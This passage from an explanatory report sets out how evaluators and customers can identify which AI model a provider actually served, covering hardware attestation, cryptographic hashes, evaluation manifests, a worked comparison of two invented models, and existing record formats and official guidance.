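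A provider that recognises test queries can also send them to the correct model and everything else to a cheaper one. The test would then find no difference, however many queries the tester sent. This is easiest with public benchmarks, where the provider only needs a list of the questions. Requests for random digits are also easy to recognise, even when reworded. The ordinary messages in the rank test are harder to spot, but Zhu, Ye and colleagues have not tried the test against a provider that knows how it works. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which a fine-tuned weaker model imitated a stronger one well enough to pass such tests.

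### Signed proof from the hardware

Some processors can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model's replies. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a processor in which even the server's owner can't read or alter the running program. When the program starts, the hardware calculates a *hash*, a short code that changes if any part of the software or weights changes. It then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer can vouch for, producing a signed statement called an *attestation*. A customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the developer published.

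If the hashes cover the weights and the server software, and the customer's connection ends inside the protected area, a valid attestation proves that those exact weights and that software handled the request. It would detect the 8-bit rounding that statistical tests often miss, and a dishonest provider would no longer benefit from recognising test queries. It could also work for closed models, because a developer can publish a hash without revealing the weights. An evaluator could record the hash during a benchmark, and customers could later check that they were getting the same model.

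The attestation covers only what the hardware measured, so it won't reveal a system prompt or router that the provider adds outside the protected area. A hash also doesn't show whether the model is good or its published scores are accurate. Customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider, and somebody has to inspect the server software, because a hash identifies a program without showing whether its template is faulty.

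Speed is probably not the main obstacle. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 GPU with and without the protection. It reduced output by 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and by 15% with a single request. The slowdown may be different for large models that run on many GPUs. Purely mathematical proofs, which need no special hardware, are much further from practical use. In work from 2022 that Gao and colleagues cite, proving a single prediction by a small image model took 41 minutes.

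Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs already supported this protection in 2025, but Cai and colleagues identified provider adoption as the main barrier. In August 2026, Wu and colleagues still described the model names on hosted endpoints as claims without cryptographic proof. Customers normally received only the reply and whatever information the provider chose to attach.

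## What an evaluation manifest must record

Two reports gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes how its authors spent an afternoon on the reports and the benchmark's code and still could not work out which score to cite. The two teams had used different scaffolds, and the version of the official scaffold was hard to recover because its maintainers had since moved the version label to other code.

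A *manifest* is a machine-readable record of everything that identifies an evaluation run. Readers can use it to see what differed between two tests, and often whether the difference matters, but it can't prove which model a provider served.

### Fields and the mistakes they prevent

| Group | What to record | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | Hash of the weights, or exact snapshot identifier | Treating two checkpoints as one model, as with o3 |
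| | Numerical precision | Giving a rounded copy the original's score |
| Access | Provider, endpoint and any known server software | Blaming GLM-4.6 for a host's failed requests |
| | Access surface | Taking an API score for a ChatGPT score |
| | Account tier and region | Missing an A/B test or gradual launch |
| | Time of each request and model identifier returned | Missing a change behind an alias |
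| Instructions and settings | System prompt, chat template and prompt template | Blaming Kimi K2 for tool calls that a faulty template prevented |
| | Temperature, reasoning effort and reply limit | Taking cut-off replies for wrong answers |
| Routing and safeguards | Router, fallback model and the items each model answered | Crediting Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers |
| | Safeguards switched on or off | Taking a classifier's block for a lack of ability |
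| Harness and scaffold | Exact code version, tools, memory policy, limits and test environment | Reading Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% as a change in the model |
| Test data | Hash of the file, items used and items left out | Comparing 477 problems with 500 |
| Scoring | Extraction rule, metric, number of attempts and any judge model | Comparing success within four attempts with success in one |
| Results per item | Reply, mark and token count, with errors and refusals labelled | Marking a retired model's error messages as wrong answers |
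| Evaluator | Who ran and paid for the test, and how many runs they made | Taking the best of five runs for a typical one |

The saved replies are especially valuable because anyone can mark them again. Verma generated one set of answers to GSM8K with Qwen3-8B and marked it using three rules for extracting the final answer. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.4%, while a looser pattern search gave 54.6%. An evaluator who had kept only the 54.6% score could not have worked out later that the extraction rule had lowered it.

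Listing the items matters even when two evaluators choose them by the same procedure. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from the HELM suite and compared the results with HELM's official records question by question. On one benchmark, the two sets had no questions in common. The data-processing software had reordered the rows, so the same procedure selected different examples.

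On another benchmark, the official records for the Pythia model contained only empty replies, which HELM had scored as 0. The local run produced text and got a low score above 0. The empty replies point to a fault in how the official run served the model, which someone with only the averages might have mistaken for a small difference in ability.

The manifest must also define the metric, because one name can cover several calculations. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It is $e^{L/N}$, where $L$ is the model's total prediction error and $N$ is the length of the text. For the same predictions, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 if $N$ is the number of tokens and 8.79 if $N$ is the number of words (Batzner et al.).

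Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend counting agent failures by type, such as refusals, endless loops, tool errors and timeouts. These counts help distinguish a weak agent from a slow server, as with DigitalOcean's timeouts on Terminal-Bench.

### What a hash identifies

A *cryptographic hash* identifies a file by its contents, not by the name somebody gave it. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into a hash of 64 characters. The same contents always give the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that share one. The hash of the word "foo" begins with 2c26b46b68ff, but if an invisible line break follows the word, the hash begins with b5bb9d8014a0.

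Test environments for agents usually come as *containers*, packages of files and programs that run the same way on different computers. A container's *tag*, such as "latest", is a label that its owner can move to another container, as a provider can point an alias to another model. A container's *digest* is a hash of its contents, so changing the contents changes the digest.

Build instructions cannot fully replace a digest. MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, gives users a command for building its container, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that the digest will vary from one build to the next. Publishing the finished container and its digest lets everyone use the same container.

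Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but different hashes don't show that the difference matters. Saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash without changing the model. An evaluator who finds a mismatch has to look at the files or run both versions.

A hash can also be correct but useless. Verma's sample manifest gives the chat template's hash as e3b0c44298fc…, which is the start of the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. Verma labels the values as examples, so this isn't an error in his results. In a real manifest, the same hash would suggest that the software had failed to load the template before hashing it.

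Evaluators should record the whole hash. Seven characters are usually enough to find a version in a project's history, but they allow only about 268 million combinations. Someone who wanted to pass off one file as another could match those seven characters by trial and error in minutes on an ordinary computer.

### How firmly a record identifies the model

Outsiders can rarely get a hash for a closed model, so a manifest has to identify it in some weaker way. The claims that a score can support depend on how firmly the record identifies the model:

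| Identification | What a later reader can do | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of weights on the evaluator's own server | Obtain the same files and repeat the test | Claims about those weights, with the stated software |
| Dated snapshot | Repeat the test until the provider retires the snapshot, trusting that the model has not changed | Claims about that version as the provider served it |
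| Alias with request times and returned identifiers | Check the dates against known updates | Claims about the service behind that name during the test |
| Product name and date | Compare the date with news and release notes | Claims about what that account received that day |

A hash of the weight files is evidence of which weights produced the replies only if someone knows that the server loaded those files. When an evaluator rents an open model from a host, the manifest can include the hash of the developer's published files, but the evaluator has only the host's word that the server used them. The manifest should mark the hash as unverified unless the host provides a hardware attestation.

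When an evaluator requests a model by an alias such as "castor-latest", the provider may return a dated identifier such as "castor-2-2026-08-14". The evaluator can then attribute the result to that snapshot, as long as the provider labels replies honestly.

The manifest must record the time of each request as well as the date of the run. Suppose an evaluator asks 1,000 questions over four days and the provider updates the alias after question 600. With request times, the evaluator can separate the replies given before the update from those given after it. If the questions were in random order, those asked before and after the update should be about equally hard. If they were sorted by subject, the evaluator might mistake a move from history to physics for a decline in the model.

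Moghadasi and Ghaderi require a run date so that readers can check it against a provider's list of changes. They acknowledge that they can't make providers publish such a list.

Weak identification of the model is sometimes enough. A journalist studying what free ChatGPT users saw on a particular day needs the product, account type and date. A hash of model weights wouldn't help, because those users may not have been served by that model. However, those three details would be a poor basis for a claim about the underlying model.

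### Two manifests compared

Suppose a reader wants to know whether Castor 2, a closed model, is better at science questions than Heron 30B, an open one. Both models and their results are invented. The test is GPQA-Diamond, and both evaluators have published their results for each question.

| Field | Heron 30B | Castor 2 | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact | Hashes of all weight files, 16-bit | Snapshot castor-2-2026-08-14 | Nothing, as this is the difference under test |
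| Endpoint | Laboratory's own server, vLLM 0.11.0 | Developer's API, EU region, standard account | Ignore if the claim is about Castor 2 as served |
| Date | 3 September | 10 September | Ignore for pinned models, apart from any date in the prompt |
| System prompt | None | None sent, but the provider may add one | Bridge run |
| Prompt template | Hash 91c4… | Hash 91c4… | Nothing |
| Temperature | 0.6, as its developer recommends | Provider's default | Ignore on this test |
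| Reply limit | 32,000 tokens; 6 of 792 replies cut off | 64,000 tokens; none cut off | Ignore, as it affects at most 0.8 points |
| Fallback | None | Castor 1.5 answered 24 questions | Forbids using the total as Castor 2's own score |
| Harness | Inspect, commit 7be2… | Inspect, commit 7be2… | Nothing |
| Test data | Hash d03a…, all 198 questions | Hash d03a…, all 198 questions | Nothing |
| Answer extraction | Version 2 | Version 1 | Mark the saved replies again with one version |
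| Attempts | Four per question, averaged | One per question | Ignore, but calculate each error separately |
| Evaluator | Independent laboratory, one run | Castor's developer, number of runs unknown | Bridge run |
| Score | 75.0% (594 of 792 replies) | 78.8% (156 of 198 replies) | |

Castor 2 appears to lead by 3.8 points, but 24 of its answers came from an older model, Castor 1.5, which got 15 of them right. Castor 2 itself answered 174 questions and got 141 right. Its score on the whole test would have been 71.2% if it had got all 24 diverted questions wrong and 83.3% if it had got them all right. Heron's 75.0% lies between those limits, so the totals can't show which model is better at answering science questions.

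Results for each question allow a better comparison, on only the 174 questions that Castor 2 answered itself. Castor 2 scored 81.0% on these and Heron scored 77.2%, a lead of 3.9 points that chance could easily explain on so short a test. Heron scored only 59.4% on the other 24 questions, so they were probably harder. An evaluator who compared Castor 2's 81.0% with Heron's 75.0% on the full test would overstate the lead as 6 points.

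A bridge run can address both the system prompt and the unknown number of runs. The laboratory would run the same Castor 2 snapshot on several days in the setup it used for Heron. If the scores stayed close to the developer's 78.8%, the reader could use that figure with more confidence. At an average of 10,000 tokens per reply and $20 per million tokens, each run would cost about $40.

The extraction rules don't require another run because both evaluators saved the replies. The temperature difference is probably harmless, since changes in temperature had no clear effect on gpt-oss on this benchmark. The evaluator would have to check whether temperature matters on a different kind of test or with an older model.

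These decisions change if the reader wants to know which option gives a customer more right answers. Castor 1.5 then counts as part of the candidate, because customers with the fallback switched on get its answers too. The reader can compare 78.8% with 75.0% after re-marking the replies and making the bridge run. Heron's score would still apply only to people who run it on a similar server, so a customer who rents it from a host would need a separate test.

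A missing field can be worse than a mismatch. If Castor's developer had not recorded how many questions went to Castor 1.5, the reader couldn't have calculated any limits for Castor 2. A different hash for the test data would also have stopped the comparison, but once somebody found out which questions had changed, the evaluators could have compared the models on the rest.

### Existing formats for evaluation records

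Batzner and colleagues created Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public database for evaluation results. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each run has a file that records its source, the model, the settings, the scores, and whether the model's developer or an independent party ran the test. A second file can hold the prompt, reply and score for each question.

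The format accepts incomplete records because requiring complete ones would exclude most published results. It also keeps conflicting results, such as LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8, which are both valid records.

The provider or platform that ran the model is missing or marked as unknown in 98% of the database's rows. That figure depends heavily on one source, since about 71% of the results came from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. When Batzner and colleagues gave each of the 31 source formats equal weight, 27% of rows on average named the platform and 23% gave the temperature. Most results would still be hard to tie to an endpoint, but evaluation software and leaderboards often keep better records than the 98% suggests.

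Each record in Every Eval Ever describes one run of one model, and the format only partly supports tests with several agents. Castor 2's result would therefore not fit neatly. The evaluator could mention Castor 1.5 in a free-form field, but a program searching the database for Castor 2's scores might miss that note.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi offer a template for agent tests that includes the container's digest, a hash of the system prompt, the number of attempts, the run date and the cost. The template also lacks fields for a fallback model and the identifier the endpoint returns. Evaluators who use either format for a model like Fable 5 need to add those fields.

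Moghadasi and Ghaderi also audited twelve papers that introduced well-known benchmarks, using the same five groups of information that their template covers. For each group, a paper got 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none:

| Information | Eight agent benchmarks | Four older static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, items and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
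| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers gave a container digest or the cost of running the models. The missing costs lower the agent papers' average the most. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness group lowers it, but without that group the average would be slightly lower, at 0.36.

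The audit is small, and a single person scored each paper once, not fully consistently. The SWE-bench paper named its sampling method and number of attempts, which the audit's rules treat as full disclosure of the settings, but it got only 0.5 because it didn't name the inference engine. The AgentBench paper also omitted the engine and got 1. Raising SWE-bench's score to 1 would change the agent average only from 0.38 to 0.39, so the overall finding would still hold. However, that finding describes papers that introduced benchmarks, some of them several years old, and may not apply to papers that report scores for current models.

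### Manifests and replay bundles

Someone who wants to repeat a test and get exactly the same text needs more than the settings. Verma distinguishes a manifest from a *replay bundle*. With a manifest, another evaluator can check how the test worked and run it again under the same intended conditions. A replay bundle adds what is needed for the closest possible repetition:

- the prompts and outputs themselves
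- the order and timing of requests, and how the server grouped them into batches
- the state of the server's cache
- the state of any random-number generators
- a copy of the whole software environment

Recording the random seed isn't enough to reproduce a model's output, because the seed controls only deliberate random choices, not the effects of batching or software. In one of Verma's experiments, changing only the software that computes *attention*, the part of the calculation that relates tokens to one another, altered the text for 39% to 55% of prompts.

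A manifest is enough for most purposes, because changes in the wording of replies matter little if the new run's score differs only by chance. A replay bundle is more useful to an engineer investigating why one server gives different replies from another. Customers of a closed model can't create a complete bundle, because they don't see the provider's batches or cache.

Verma recommends creating the manifest before the run starts and adding the hashes of the results afterwards. An automatic check should then reject the run if a required field is missing or the manifest names a movable version such as "main". The advice is sensible, but Verma doesn't publish the run records or code for the book's own experiments, so readers can't check those results in the same way.

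### Official guidance

NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark tests, on 30 January 2026 and describes adoption as voluntary. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results. NIST plans to submit a separate draft, on documentation for datasets and models, to the private-sector process for voluntary standards.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the more detailed list. It is the guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) that excludes agent evaluations. The network has ten members, including the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July, the network still cited NIST's January draft, which suggests that NIST had not yet issued a final version.

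The network advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all relevant settings. It also advises them to keep full logs, including those of any model that acts as a judge, and to label each run as a debugging, development or final test. Evaluators who try to bypass a model's safeguards should document their methods and the effects. These recommendations cover most of the fields in the table above, but don't specifically include the returned identifier or the share of questions that a fallback model answered.

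The guidance also includes a check for faulty endpoints, in which evaluators compare results on an exploratory set with the developer's published scores. The suggested set has 2 to 5 questions, which is enough to notice empty replies but little else. If a fault lowered a model's accuracy from 80% to 40%, the model would still get at least three of five questions right about 32% of the time.

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility, internal validity and external validity, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Internal validity means that the test supports the conclusion under its own conditions, and external validity means that the conclusion holds in real use. A company would need to record most of a manifest's fields to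 demonstrate reproducibility. Describing the access surface and safeguards would help with external validity.

### Secrecy, cost and private test questions

A developer that regards its system prompt or scaffold as a trade secret can publish a hash of the text instead. An auditor who later sees the text can recompute the hash to confirm that the developer has not changed the text. A plain hash doesn't hide short or common text, though, because anyone can hash a guess such as "You are a helpful assistant" and see whether it matches. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the developer keeps the string secret until the audit.

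Hashing doesn't work for settings that readers need to interpret the score. From a hash of the number of attempts, readers couldn't tell whether a score came from a single attempt or the best of four. These settings reveal little about how a company built its model, so the trade-secret argument for withholding them is weak.

Security is a better reason for withholding some details, because a full log from a test of safeguards might contain working instructions for bypassing them. The evaluator can keep those instructions in a restricted log and publish which safeguards were on, how many attempts the testers made and how long they spent.

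Owners of private benchmarks can also publish useful results without revealing the questions, by giving each question a random identifier and releasing only the marks each model received. Other people can then compare two models question by question and estimate how much of the difference is due to chance, but they can't re-mark the replies or check whether a question was faulty. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that keeps its test data hidden from models before testing.

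Keeping records usually takes little storage or programming. A run of 198 questions with 10,000-token replies produces about 8 megabytes of text. Long agent runs with screenshots take up more space, but they are also the most expensive to repeat. Moghadasi and Ghaderi made two existing agent tools save a manifest after every run by adding about 30 lines to each. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their database would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars.

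An evaluator with little time should prioritize information that nobody can recover later. The harness settings may still be in the code next year, but the returned identifiers, request times and replies will be gone unless someone saves them during the run.

### Self-declared fields and private audits

A complete manifest can still be wrong. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's checking program confirms that the required fields are present and have the right type, but it would accept a temperature of 999. It also can't detect whether a developer ran the test ten times and submitted the manifest from the best run. Problems like these could have more serious consequences as evaluation results increasingly influence certification and insurance decisions, according to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026).

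Recording the fields automatically prevents typing errors, but the harness can record only the settings it sent. When OpenRouter failed to pass the correct reasoning-effort setting to Amazon Bedrock, an automatic record would have shown "high" even though the model never received it. Token counts for each reply could have revealed the problem, since replies at low and high effort would have been about equally long.

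Registering a test in advance makes it harder to hide unfavourable runs. The evaluator records the benchmark, settings and number of runs before starting, then accounts for every run in the results. This works best when an independent body holds the register, because a company could otherwise run trials first and register only the setup that did well.

Developers could instead show the full manifest only to auditors. An auditor could compare the published score with the saved replies, check the hash of the weights and ask about runs that the developer left out. This protects secret prompts, dangerous instructions and private test questions better than publication does, and gives more assurance than the developer's word.

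Readers would still have to trust the auditor, who may depend on the developer for payment or access. Customers also can't tell from an auditor's approval whether a score applies to them. A customer who plans to use the API without a fallback needs to know how many benchmark questions the fallback model answered, even if an auditor has confirmed that the total score is correct. The developer therefore has to publish the model identifier, dates, effort setting, attempts, omitted items, scoring rule, safeguards and fallback share. It can share the prompts, weights and full logs with the auditor only.
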